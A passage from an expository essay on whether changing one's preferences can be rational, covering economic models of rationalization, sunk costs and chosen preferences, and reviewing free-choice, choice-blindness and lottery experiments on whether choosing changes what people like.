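| Drive to the game | −120 | 0 | −120 × (1 − γ) |

He therefore drives to the game if 120 × (1 − γ) is less than 100, which is true when γ is greater than 1/6. If the ticket had cost *p* dollars instead, the same reasoning shows that he would go when

γ > 20 / (20 + p).

With a $20 ticket, he would go only if γ were above 1/2, and with a free one, he would not go at any value of γ. The more he paid, the less he has to care about justifying himself in order to go.

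Eyster and colleagues use two variations to show what causes the result. In one, Bob gets the ticket free but loses $100 to an unusually high utility bill. He stays home, because he didn't choose the bill and so has no decision to justify. In the other, he pays $100 for a financial option that will earn him $180 if he exercises it in good weather and lose him another $20 in a snowstorm. When it snows, he lets the option expire, because he can't convince himself that losing $120 is better than losing $100. This is hard to explain if people like Bob simply hate waste, since an unused option is wasted too.

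Some evidence suggests that responsibility matters in this way. Eyster and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Martens and Orzen, in which sunk costs had a substantially larger effect on people who had made the first investment decision themselves. They also cite Marius Guenzel's study of corporate acquisitions. When an acquisition cost more than expected for reasons that arose after the decision, the company was less willing to sell what it had bought, but this effect was much smaller if the chief executive who had led the deal stepped down. Other studies have found no effect of sunk costs. Guenzel's result also doesn't show that the executives came to value their acquisitions more, since they may have been protecting their reputations.

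### Whether Bob gains anything

Bob loses $20 in real utility by going. His enthusiasm only spares him from admitting a mistake, whereas Dorst's soundtrack made the musical more enjoyable. If Bob could make the game worth $300 to himself in the same way, driving there would leave him $100 better off than staying home. But then he would have the same reason to work up his enthusiasm if the ticket had been free, and in the model he doesn't.

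It isn't clear that he made one. Before he knew the weather, Bob stood to gain $80 if it was fine and lose $100 if it snowed and he stayed home. If *q* is the probability of snow, buying the ticket was worth

80 × (1 − q) − 100q = 80 − 180q

on average, so it was a good decision if *q* was below 4/9. Eyster and colleagues assume that Bob judges the purchase by what he knows now, and they cite evidence that people exaggerate how well they could have predicted events. They accept that the assumption is less plausible for something like roulette, where gamblers can easily remember that they couldn't have known. If Bob remembered this about the snow, he could stay home without feeling that he had anything to justify.

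Foresight would help him only a little. If he is sophisticated, he knows before he buys the ticket that he will drive through any snowstorm and end up with −120 instead of −100, so he will buy it only if *q* is below 2/5. His plan makes sense given what he expects of himself, but he would do better if he could expect not to drive in a snowstorm.

### What choices can reveal

Eyster and colleagues prove that a theorist can't explain every pattern of choices by inventing rationales. If we could observe enough of someone's second-stage choices, we could determine their real utility function, their set of rationales and γ, apart from the choice of scale and any rationales that would never make a difference.

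The first step is to look at what people choose when they had no alternatives earlier. They have nothing to justify, so their choices reveal their real utility. The next step is to give them an alternative to pass up, and look for two options that they now find equally attractive, one that they can fully justify and one that they can't. The second must have a higher real utility to make up for the discomfort of choosing it, and the difference in utility measures that discomfort. A complete record of choices would have to include what people do after first choices that they would never sensibly make, so Eyster and colleagues suppose that people occasionally make a first choice by mistake.

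The theorem requires that no rationale is indifferent to everything. Suppose Bob could adopt what Eyster and colleagues call a "stoic" rationale, on which all courses of action are equally good. Whatever he did, he would have done as well as he could, so the shortfall would always be zero. He would maximize his real utility and stay home. The theory would then predict the same behaviour as standard economics.

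Economists who apply the theory therefore have to decide which rationales people can believe. Eyster and colleagues suggest allowing only rationales that some people would act on with full information. Some fans would pay $100 for a game even if they knew they would have to drive through a snowstorm, but practically nobody would pay $100 to eat the ticket. This seems a sensible way to predict what Bob will do, but it is no guide to what he should do, because the stoic rationale would be the best one for him. It would save him $20, spare him a bad drive, and leave him with no regrets. He would only need to stop minding about the ticket, not become indifferent to everything.

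The theorem also leaves open what a rationale is. In the example so far it has been a taste for basketball, but Eyster and colleagues show that the same formula covers someone who changes his estimate of a probability, such as by deciding that the roads are probably safe. It also covers an employee who can influence the standards by which his boss will judge his past decisions, and who makes his later decisions to look good by those standards. We could therefore learn from a complete record of Bob's choices exactly how strongly he was drawn to justify himself, but not whether he had come to value the game more, deceived himself about the roads, or prepared an excuse for his family, which are very different from the point of view of rationality.

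### Choosing an outlook

In Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences, people change their outlook to get more out of the future, whether or not they have made a mistake. As before, when they value a future action, they give weight λ to their present outlook and 1 − λ to the new one. Bernheim and colleagues call a low λ a flexible mindset.

Suppose a lawyer is thinking of becoming a farmer. If she stays a lawyer and keeps her present outlook, her life is worth 6 to her. If she takes up farming and the outlook that goes with it, she will rate her life at 9, but by her present outlook it is worth only 2. She values the change at

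(1 − λ) × 9 + λ × 2 = 9 − 7λ,

which is more than 6 if λ is below 3/7. So a lawyer with a λ of 0.3 will buy the farm, and one with a λ of 0.6 will stay in her office.

She has to consider the outlook and the life together, because she can't control what she will do once her outlook has changed. For example, she can't have a farmer's cheerfulness and keep practising law if a farmer's outlook would lead her to sell the practice.

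Once she is a farmer, she won't go back. By her new outlook, practising law is worth less than 9, or she wouldn't have wanted to farm. By a lawyer's outlook it is worth 6. Any weighted average of the two is also less than 9. Bernheim and colleagues prove a more general result for naive choosers, who wrongly expect to keep each new outlook forever. The proof assumes that for every action there is one outlook that values it more highly than any other outlook does. For someone to switch from one life to another, the gain from judging each life by its own outlook has to outweigh the loss by her present outlook. In the lawyer's case, this means that

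(1 − λ) × (9 − 6) > λ × (6 − 2).

The right-hand side is positive, so the new life must score higher by its own outlook than the old life did by its own. Each switch moves her up this ranking, so she can never return to where she started.

This is reassuring about money pumps, for much the same reason as von Weizsäcker's result about people who tend to keep what they have. But a person can keep moving up the ranking without reaching an option she had reason to choose. Bricker's complacency pill, for example, ranks near the top. Suppose the lawyer would rate her life at 10 if she took the pill, and now rates drugged contentment at −2. By the formula, the pill is worth 10 − 12λ to her, so she will take it instead of staying as she is if her λ is below 1/3. She will do so without ever cycling or being exploited by a trader.

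The result also depends on comparing the strength of different outlooks, as Bykvist's theory did. Suppose we add 1 to every rating that the farming outlook gives. Her preferences as a farmer stay the same, but becoming a farmer is now worth 10 − 8λ, and she will do it if λ is below 1/2. Liu (2026) points out in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* that the model assumes such comparisons, and that altering the ratings of one outlook alone may change what people choose.

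Liu studies people whose outlook is a mixture. Suppose someone is half drawn to city life and half to country life. The city outlook rates the city at 1, the suburbs at 0 and the country at −3, and the country outlook rates them the other way round. By her mixed outlook, the city and the country are each worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1,

so she lives in the suburbs. She could adopt the city outlook and move to the city, which she now values at

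(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ.

If λ is below 1/2, she commits to the city or the country straight away. If it is above 1/2, she stays in the suburbs with mixed feelings forever, although she would never abandon either pure outlook once she had it. Bernheim and colleagues had conjectured that inflexible people would end up with a pure outlook, but the example shows that they don't always.

It works only because both outlooks rate the suburbs exactly the same. Liu also proves that if every option has a single pure outlook that rates it highest, then any equilibrium (a pattern of choices that none of the agent's successive selves would want to depart from) eventually leads to a pure outlook. But if the two ratings of the suburbs are close enough, she will very probably still be living there after any number of years chosen in advance. Nobody could tell from a few decades of her behaviour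 whether she was torn for life or changing extremely slowly.

None of this establishes which λ a person ought to have. Pettigrew's theory, in which present and future selves share the decision, uses the same arithmetic, but it concerns how much weight each self should get, while λ measures only the weight each actually gets. Liu cautions that even when people's satisfaction stabilizes over time, this doesn't provide a way to rank policies that would give them different preferences. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, similarly objects that models dividing a person into several selves don't clearly determine what is good for the person, because someone must first decide which self's preferences count.

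### Changing a belief instead

The clearest case of an orderly agent making an error comes from a model in which people's values stay fixed and their beliefs change. In *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, Yang (2025) imagines a worker who considers a job in a chemical plant during a recession. He thinks the chemical he would handle is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. Working there is worth 2 to him if it is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, or −1 on average. Being out of work in a recession is worth −4, so he takes the job. Later the economy recovers, and leaving would be worth 0. By his original beliefs he should leave, and at the start he would have wanted to sign a contract committing him to do so.

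But he is afraid while he works there, and he can reduce the fear by deciding that the chemical is probably safe. Yang represents this as a game between three players inside the worker. The first takes the job, the second picks a belief, and the third decides whether to stay. The second player wants the job to look good, but also dislikes moving far from the original belief without any new information. If *b* is the probability of poison that this player settles on, then staying seems to be worth

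2 × (1 − b) − 4b = 2 − 6b,

so the worker stays if *b* has fallen below 1/3. By the odds he started with, this loses him 1 on average compared with leaving.

Eyster and colleagues' theory would predict that the worker leaves. Whether the chemical is safe or poisonous, taking the job was at least as good as being out of work in the recession, so he has no mistake to justify. In Yang's model, the worker is trying to feel better about a risk, and he can do this even when his earlier choice was clearly right. An experimenter could therefore compare the theories by giving people a risky option that was plainly the best available, then seeing whether they stick with it when offered a better one.

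Yang gives six axioms about a person's choices and proves that the axioms hold if and only if the choices fit the game. Five of them describe an ordinary forward-looking agent who maximizes expected utility. The other allows the worker to depart from his earlier plan in a way that is consistent with reducing dissonance. His behaviour is therefore systematic, and an economist could infer from his choices how strongly he needs reassurance. But he has still lowered his estimate of a danger without evidence that the danger is lower, which is epistemically irrational.

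A consumer who rationalizes his choices isn't necessarily easy to exploit, however. Yang also considers a monopolist who sells customers a product and later offers them an add-on. Customers who have talked themselves into liking the product will pay more for the add-on. But the seller also has a reason to attract more customers to the original product, and Yang finds that consumers are always better off than if the seller had offered both items at once.

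It can be hard to tell a change of belief from a change of taste by watching what someone does. Aesop's fox might walk away from the vine because he has lost his taste for grapes, because he has come to believe that these ones are sour, or because he has stopped caring whether food is sweet. To learn more, we could offer him a bowl of grapes that he knows to be ripe, or a bet on whether the grapes on the vine are sweet, which he should turn down only if his beliefs have changed.

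### Choosing only what one can justify

People can also rationalize without changing their values or their beliefs about the options. *Rationalization* (Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, 2013) takes up the psychoanalyst Ernest Jones's 1908 remark about "the necessity of providing an explanation". Dee, the person in the model, has fixed preferences, but she can choose an option only if she has a rationale for it, meaning a ranking she finds acceptable that puts that option first.

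Dee prefers seeing a movie to working, and working to visiting a relative in hospital. She has two rationales available. If her work is pressing, she should work. If it isn't, visiting the hospital is best, the movie is second and work is last. When she can either work or see the movie, she tells herself that her work can wait, and goes to the movie. When she can also visit her relative, this rationale no longer justifies the movie, because someone with time to spare should go to the hospital. So she tells herself that her work is pressing, and works.

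Dee's preferences are perfectly ordered and never change, though an observer who saw her drop the movie for work as soon as the hospital became possible might think they had changed or made no sense. She still does badly by them, because the movie was available both times and she couldn't choose it once an option she didn't want was added. Dee can't act on the preference she has, whereas Bob acts on one he has talked himself into.

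The need for an excuse can also improve people's behaviour. Cherepanov and colleagues mention a manager who could profit from fraud but stays honest because he or she has no convincing story that would make it acceptable. If someone supplied the story, the manager might commit the fraud without any change in preferences.

The theory is testable because a justification that works on a long menu must also work on a shorter one. Suppose Dee chooses the movie when the only other option is work, and also chooses it from a long menu that includes work. Under the theory, she then can't choose work from any shorter version of that menu that includes the movie. But Cherepanov and colleagues show that their main version of the theory, in which preferences are ordered as Dee's are, fits any pattern of choices among three options.

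Cherepanov and colleagues discuss an experiment by Snyder and colleagues in which people could watch a movie alone or with a person in a wheelchair. When the movie was the same either way, many chose to watch with the other person, but when the movies differed, many chose to watch alone. The natural interpretation is that they wanted to avoid the person all along and needed a difference between the movies as an excuse. Cherepanov and colleagues' theory can represent this, but it can also represent someone who would have liked the company and couldn't justify it when the movies differed. Both people would make the same choices, so to decide between these explanations, we need to assume something about which choices people find easy to justify.

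### Preferences that change for a reason

The remaining models come closer to giving a standard for rational preference change. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) propose that people's preferences depend on which properties of the options matter to them at the time. Suppose someone choosing a cake ranks sweet and healthy first, only healthy second, only sweet third, and neither last. When both properties matter to her, she prefers a healthy cake without sugar to a sweet, unhealthy one. When only sweetness matters to her, she prefers the sweet one. Her preference between the cakes has reversed, but her ranking of the combinations of properties hasn't changed.

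The student might be similar. In March he was thinking about sunshine and small classes, and by May about his brother and the motorcycle. If the weight he would have given each set of considerations stayed the same throughout, we can describe him as a single agent whose attention shifted. This claim is more specific than saying he always wanted "WashU, gladly", because it implies that he would rank other colleges by the same properties.

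Dietrich and List use two axioms. The first requires a person to be indifferent between options that share all the properties that matter to her. The second requires her preference between two options to stay the same if a further property that neither option has comes to matter to her. Neither axiom restricts why a property comes to matter, so a car owner who thinks only about the merits of the car she bought can satisfy both. Dietrich and List distinguish a thin, formal concept of rationality from a thicker, substantive one, and she may be rational in the thin sense even if she deliberately ignores the car's rust.

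Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2022), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, restrict how a person's preferences can change over time. Their example is an employer who judges candidates by education, experience and gender. Under their "principle of sufficient reason", her preferences may change only if she starts or stops counting one of these attributes. If she decides to ignore gender, she has to ignore it for every candidate, and can't start to favour one particular woman. Under their "principle of deliberation", she can't then go back to counting gender unless she has also changed her mind in the meantime about something else, such as education. If nothing else had changed, going back would mean she hadn't thought the matter through the first time.

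Boissonnet and colleagues turn these principles into axioms about choices. They prove that someone satisfies both if and only if she has a stable ranking of combinations of attributes and changes which attributes count by maximizing a meta-preference, like those that guide character planning in Elster's account. She can change her mind only about attributes she has become aware of by that time. They conclude that people who reverse their choices needn't be irrational, since they may be aligning their choices with their values.

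The first principle has much the same implication for the student as Bovens's view, since a new concern for his family would have to count in his other decisions too. The second is more demanding and conflicts with Dorst's argument. Suppose a company moves someone from sales to research and later back to sales. In research she comes to value quiet and stops caring about meeting people, and when she returns to sales, these changes reverse. On Dorst's view both changes may be rational, because each makes her happier in the job she has. By the principle of deliberation, the change back is a mistake, since nothing else about her preferences has changed. She could reply that "the job I have" is itself an attribute, but redescribing her options this way would let almost any change satisfy the principle.

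The principle seems too strict in her case. It assumes that if she thought hard enough, she would settle on the same preferences whatever her circumstances. If she wants to enjoy her work, the best preferences for her depend on what her work is, and she made no error the first time. The principle is more plausible for the employer, because whether gender should count doesn't depend on whom the employer hired last.

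Even there, it doesn't determine which way she should change. An employer who begins to discriminate can satisfy both principles as easily as one who stops. Boissonnet and colleagues also apply their model to voters who change their preferences in their own interest. They find that two voters with identical initial preferences can end up with opposite views if they become aware of the same things in a different order. One learns that a politician is corrupt before learning his party and holds the corruption against him, while the other learns his party first, becomes a supporter, and then decides that corruption doesn't matter.

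## Experiments on whether choosing changes preferences

Most of these models assume that choosing something can change how much a person wants it, or at least what the person believes about it. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance implied that people would feel uncomfortable after a choice because the option they rejected had merits and the one they chose had faults. They would therefore come to think better of the chosen option and worse of the rejected one.

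### Brehm's free-choice experiment

Brehm, whom Festinger advised at the University of Minnesota, tested this prediction in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), the appliance experiment that Dorst relies on. The participants were 225 women, mostly second-year students at the university. Each woman rated eight items worth about $15 to $30, including a toaster, a coffee-maker, a desk lamp and a portable radio. She then chose between two of them as payment for taking part. Brehm pretended to have drawn the pair at random, but he selected it using her ratings. One item was always something she had rated about 5, 6 or 7 out of 8. She had rated the other 0.5 to 1.5 points lower for a close choice, or 2 or 3 points lower for an easier one. Brehm boxed the item she chose and left it with her belongings. Later, with everything out of sight, she rated all eight items again.

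Psychologists call this a *free-choice experiment*, and they call the growth of the gap between the chosen and rejected items *spreading*. Between the two ratings, the women also read short reports on four of the items, each listing a few good and bad points. For about half the women who chose, these included the two items in their choice. Repeated ratings tend to drift back from the extremes, so Brehm estimated this drift from the items outside the choice and subtracted it:

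| | Chosen item | Rejected item | Spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close choice, no reports on the pair | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| Easier choice, no reports on the pair | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Close choice, reports on the pair | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Easier choice, reports on the pair | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Closer choices led to more spreading, as Festinger expected, although the difference was statistically significant only among women who had read about the pair. Another 30 women received an item as a gift without choosing it, and on average their ratings of it didn't change after the same correction. Brehm concluded that choosing an item had made it more desirable, and that merely owning it had not. (None of the women kept their items in the end, but he reports that only two or three resented it.)

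The table leaves out 30 women who chose between similar things, such as the toaster and the coffee-maker. In three of the four groups of these women, the gap between the two items' ratings narrowed. The groups had only 4 to 11 members, so this may have been chance. But Brehm's results give little reason to think that a woman's opinion of the coffee-maker would have fallen after she chose the toaster. Brehm also left out 48 women who chose the item they had rated lower, and this omission turned out to matter more.

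### How spreading can appear without any change

More than fifty years later, the economist M. Keith Chen argued in *Rationalization and Cognitive Dissonance* (2008) that all the studies of this kind had mistakenly treated people's ratings as perfect measurements of their preferences. If ratings contain some error, people whose preferences never change will still show spreading.

Suppose a woman's true values for a toaster and a lamp are 6 and 5. In her first ratings she happens to underrate the toaster by half a point and overrate the lamp by the same amount. When she chooses, she goes by her true values and takes the toaster. The second time she rates them, her errors average out to zero:

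| | True value | First rating | Second rating, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster (chosen) | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Lamp (rejected) | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |

The two items began with equal ratings and now differ by 1, though she likes each exactly as much as before. The experimenter could tell from her choice which rating was likely to rise, but the choice didn't cause the gap.

Her choice doesn't have to be perfectly reliable for this to happen. If she picks the item she truly prefers with probability *c*, the average spreading is

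c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1.

If *c* is 0.8, the spreading is 0.6. The spreading is zero only if *c* is 0.5, which means her choice is unrelated to what she likes.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. They assumed that ratings are right on average but imperfect, and that people's choices depend at least partly on their preferences. Suppose everyone in a group first rates the toaster above the lamp by *D*, and that this is also the average difference the second time. The people who choose the toaster will tend to like it more, relative to the lamp, than those who choose the lamp. The toaster's average lead in the second ratings will therefore be more than *D* among the first set of people and less than *D* among the second. If *p* is the share who choose the toaster, and G<sub>T</sub> and G<sub>L</sub> are its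 later leads among those who chose the toaster and the lamp, the average spreading is

p × (G<sub>T</sub> − D) + (1 − p) × (D − G<sub>L</sub>),

and both parts are positive. For example, suppose the first lead is 1 and three-quarters of people choose the toaster. If its later lead is 1.4 among them and −0.2 among the others, the average lead is still 1, but the spreading is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.6.

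Leaving out the people who chose the lamp, as Brehm did with his 48 women, doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining people still show spreading of 0.4. A comparison group that makes no choice will show none, because nobody can tell which of its members would have chosen the lamp and should also be left out. Brehm did check the 48 women and found that, if anything, their ratings had also moved towards what they chose. But Chen and Risen's argument predicts the same movement for people whose first ratings had been misleading.

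Measurement error can also produce the finer patterns that Festinger's theory predicts. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama simulated people with fixed preferences who rated 80 items, chose between pairs of them and rated them again. Their ratings showed clear spreading after close choices and hardly any after easy ones. An easy choice adds little information about preferences, since the first ratings already make it fairly clear which item the person prefers.

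To find out how much of the spreading in real people comes from error, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. All of them also chose between the prints they had initially ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after both rankings, but the prints they would later choose and reject had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. The difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

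The students in that experiment made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters, so they may not have felt much need to justify any one choice. Chen and Risen therefore ran a second experiment with 100 students, who expected to receive whichever of the two prints they chose. The spreading was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. If choosing had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 6% of the time. So about half of the spreading was not due to choosing, though choosing may have caused the rest.

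This casts doubt on earlier findings such as that of Lieberman and colleagues (2001), who found spreading in patients with amnesia. Their result suggested that people can come to prefer what they chose without remembering that they chose it. If so, the change couldn't depend on people justifying a choice they remember. But Izuma and Murayama point out that people who choose only after the second rating also show spreading, even though they have no choice to remember yet. The patients may have had stable tastes that their first rankings measured badly.

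The same problem affects *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance* (2007), in which Egan, Santos and Bloom studied four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. They picked out three stickers, A, B and C, that a child seemed to like equally. If the child chose A over B, they then offered B or C. Children chose B only 37% of the time, compared with 53% when they had received the first sticker without choosing it. Chen and Risen reply that a child who chose A over B probably had one of three orders of preference: A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B. In two of these, C comes before B. If the orders are equally common, children with fixed preferences will choose B only a third of the time.

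### Choices that reveal nothing about preferences

One remedy is to prevent people's choices from depending on what they like, so that *c* is one half. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, tried this with 96 four-year-olds. An experimenter showed them three toys that differed only in colour, then hid two in one stocking and the third in another. Half the children picked a toy from the first stocking without looking. The others had to take the toy the experimenter had moved to the top of that stocking. All the children then chose between the toy still in the first stocking and the one in the second. Of those who had picked their first toy, 67% chose the one in the second stocking, compared with 35% of those who hadn't.

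The difference is large, but the children couldn't see the colours when they made their last choice either, so it is hard to say they had come to dislike a particular toy. Izuma and Murayama object that a blind choice can't measure a preference. Part of the difference may also have come from the children who weren't allowed to pick. They tended to choose the toy they had not received, perhaps because they resented having no choice.

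To make the monkeys think they were choosing blindly, an experimenter showed each monkey two Skittles of different colours and appeared to bury both in a box of wood shavings, but secretly kept one back. The monkey found the other and seems to have taken it for its own choice. In ten later trials, the monkeys were offered the colour they had supposedly rejected and a new colour. They chose the new colour 60% of the time, compared with 49% when the experimenter had openly buried only one Skittle. But there were only seven monkeys, and their preferences could have changed during the ten trials.

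Adults can choose blindly too, if they believe they are choosing something. In the holiday experiment, Sharot and colleagues asked 21 people to rate how happy they would be to spend next year's vacation at each of 80 destinations. They then said they would flash the names of two destinations for two thousandths of a second, too briefly to read, and ask people to choose one. They actually showed a string of meaningless symbols. After people picked left or right, the computer showed them two destinations and marked the one they had supposedly chosen. People's ratings of the supposedly chosen destinations later rose by about a tenth of a point at most, on a scale from 1 to 6, and their ratings of the rejected ones didn't fall.

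This result can't come from the kind of measurement error Chen described. But the experimenters had shown participants a real article about unconscious decisions, so participants may have thought their picks revealed what they wanted deep down. Whether it is reasonable to treat a choice as evidence in this way is a separate question. *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* (Arad 2012) also raises the concern that people rarely choose blindly in real life, so their reactions to blind choices may not tell us much about ordinary ones.

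In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues instead let people choose and then misled them about what they had chosen. They showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and the person then explained why they preferred it. People noticed only about a third of these swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that something had seemed strange. This failure to notice is called *choice blindness*.

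When people saw the same pairs again, they made the same choice 93% of the time if there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time if there had. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 44%, so more often than not they chose the face they had originally rejected. At the end, they rated each face separately on a scale from 1 to 10. Without a swap, they rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher on average than the one they had rejected, but after a swap the difference was only 0.2 points.

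People might have come to like the swapped face just because they spent longer looking at it. Johansson and colleagues tested this by openly giving 20 people the face they had rejected and asking them to look at it for ten seconds. These people later repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% in a similar group who had been tricked into believing they had chosen the rejected face. That belief therefore seems to have made a difference. But the tricked group also gave reasons for liking the face, so the experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of the belief.

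Dorst's argument gives people more reason to like what they have than to dislike what they missed, so it matters whether the change is in the rating of the chosen item or the rejected one. In Brehm's experiment, most of the spreading after a close choice came from lower ratings of the rejected item. But Izuma and Murayama found the same pattern in their simulated people when both items had high ratings. Some high ratings are too high by accident, so they tend to fall the next time, and the item the person truly likes less falls further. Brehm's correction for drift doesn't remove this difference, because it depends only on an item's first rating, not on whether the woman chose it. In the holiday experiment, only the ratings of the chosen items changed, and in the final ratings of the faces, most of the change was in the face people believed they had chosen. Adults may therefore do more of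 the rationalizing that Dorst can defend than Brehm's results suggest.

### Choices people make for themselves

Arad's design uses real judgements and no tricks. Students read descriptions of three women who hoped to adopt a five-year-old orphan. One group chose between woman A and woman B, and then among A, B and C. The other group chose among all three straight away. Arad assigned students to the groups at random and counted everyone in them, so the groups should have started with the same preferences. But 47% of the students who saw all three women at once chose C, compared with 32% of those who had already chosen between A and B.

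The students who had already made a choice had also had more time to get to know A and B, which alone could have put C at a disadvantage. Another of Arad's experiments makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. She asked people to divide an imaginary $55,000 among three charities. Half of them had already chosen one of the first two charities to receive a smaller donation, and on average they gave it $13,004 more than the one they had rejected. Those who divided the money first and chose afterwards gave their choice only $8,861 more. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because the people who chose first had read about both of the charities they chose between.

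Participants in Arad's experiments gave away nothing of their own, and those in the holiday study did not go on the holidays. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023) tested whether choosing affects preferences when people play for money. In a preregistered experiment, they offered participants pairs of lotteries. One lottery in each initial pair was obviously better, for example because it had the same prizes but a higher chance of winning the larger one. The lottery the experimenters were interested in was the better one for half the participants and the worse one for the other half. The experimenters could therefore determine what participants chose without deceiving them, as long as participants preferred more money to less.

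People then chose between the target lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. For example, they chose between a 32% chance of £4.70, with £1.50 otherwise, and a 38% chance of £3.70, with £1.70 otherwise. Among the 586 people who had always picked the better lottery in the first stage, those who had chosen the target lotteries chose them again in an average of 6.05 of 8 pairs, while those who had rejected them chose them in 6.02.

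This is good evidence that merely choosing something doesn't always make people like it more. It is weaker evidence about Brehm's subjects. Someone who takes the better of two lotteries gives up nothing, so she has no discomfort to relieve, but someone who takes the toaster has to do without the lamp. Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that they didn't test choices with trade-offs like this. The student, too, would have had little to rationalize if WashU had been better than Pomona in every way.

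### How large the effect is

To compare studies that use different scales, psychologists divide the difference between two averages by the typical variation between scores. The result is called *d*. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, people who chose before the second ranking showed 1 place more spreading, and the typical variation was about 2.6 places, so *d* was about 0.4.

An earlier review of experiments that didn't correct for measurement error put the average effect at 0.61. Izuma and Murayama combined four comparisons that did correct for it and got an average of 0.26. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and estimated the effect at 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that journals had exaggerated the effect by publishing only the successful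 studies.

That is about a third less than the uncorrected figure, but clearly more than zero. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that someone who has made a choice will show more spreading than someone in the comparison group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the art prints, it amounts to one extra place, shared between the print that moves up and the one that moves down. Johansson and colleagues report a larger effect of 0.73 for the final ratings of the faces, but it isn't directly comparable because they calculated it from 240 trials with only 40 people and had misled the participants about which face they liked.

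An effect of this size is also much smaller than the student's change of heart about WashU. This might be because people react more strongly to a choice about the next four years of their lives than to one between two posters. It might also be because the student learned a lot about WashU between March and May, or because he had liked it more than he realized. We can't tell which from an average over studies of small choices.

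### What a changed rating can mean

Even when choosing changes people's ratings, it may not change what they value. A higher rating for a toaster can reflect a stronger desire for it or a better opinion of its quality, and Brehm's instructions allowed for both. He told the women that an item's desirability was its net usefulness, based on its attractiveness, its quality and how much they needed it. A woman might also have thought and felt the same about the toaster as before, but decided that something she had chosen deserved a higher number.

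Experimenters can rule out some changes in how people use a scale. If someone becomes more generous, all her ratings rise by the same amount. Sharot and colleagues removed any such shift by subtracting each person's average rating in each session. But she might also spread her ratings out more the second time, so that two items she still values at 6 and 5 end up 1.5 points apart instead of 1. Rankings avoid this problem, and so do later choices, like those among Arad's three women or between the faces. An earlier brain-imaging study by Izuma and colleagues also found that activity in the ventral striatum, an area that responds to rewards, changed in the same pattern as people's ratings, so the change isn't only in the numbers people write down.

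Separating changes in values from changes in beliefs is harder. The holiday experiment is among the best evidence that choosing changes preferences, but its participants predicted how happy they would be in each place. Someone who now expects to be happier in Greece may care more about beaches than she did, or may have decided that Greek beaches are less crowded than she thought. If she hasn't learned anything about Greece, the second change looks like wishful thinking. A later choice is just as ambiguous, since she might book the trip for either reason.

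To find out what had changed, Arad asked 261 people to compare women A and B on seven criteria, such as health, income and social life, and to say how important each criterion was. People who had already chosen A preferred her attributes by an average of 4.23 points on a scale from −21 to 21, compared with 2.43 points among those who chose A after making the comparisons. The people who had already chosen A also gave more weight to the criteria on which they thought she was better. Among those who chose B, the order made little difference.

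These people seem to have changed their minds about what matters in an adoptive parent without learning anything new about the women. They resemble the car buyer who decides that fuel efficiency is less important because the efficient car is unavailable. Dorst defends the student's change by saying that it would make the student's own life go better. These people couldn't say the same, because the child was imaginary and wouldn't have been living with them. If choosing led them to misjudge who would be a good mother, the change was a mistake.

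The lotteries left much less room for changes of belief, because people could see all the prizes and probabilities. Any change would have been mainly in how much they liked taking risks, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic found none. Repeating their experiment with choices that involve a real sacrifice would be useful. With holidays, experimenters could use bets to check for changes of belief, as with the fox and his grapes. If people who blindly picked Greece became more eager to go there but made the same bets about its weather as before, that would be better evidence that their values had changed.

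## Whether the change lasts and makes people happier

The expected-value argument needs more than a higher rating after a choice. The student has to enjoy WashU more than he otherwise would have, and for long enough to repay whatever the change costs him. Suppose that coming to like WashU adds 1 point to his enjoyment in his first month there, and that each month he keeps a fraction *r* of the previous month's gain. Over four years he gains

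1 + r + r² + … + r⁴⁷ = (1 − r⁴⁸) / (1 − r).

This comes to about 2 points if *r* is 0.5 and about 31 if *r* is 0.98. Even 2 points are worth having if he gives up nothing for them, but a gain that was gone by Christmas might not make up for later turning down a good job to stay near his family.

### Holidays three years later

Most free-choice experiments take the second rating within minutes. *When Flexibility Is Stable* (Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues, 2012) describes two early experiments with longer delays, which had conflicting results. Frey and colleagues found that the spreading in people's ratings of books persisted half an hour after the choice. Walster found that people choosing between jobs seemed to regret their choice after 4 minutes and favoured it after 15, but had returned to their original ratings after 90.

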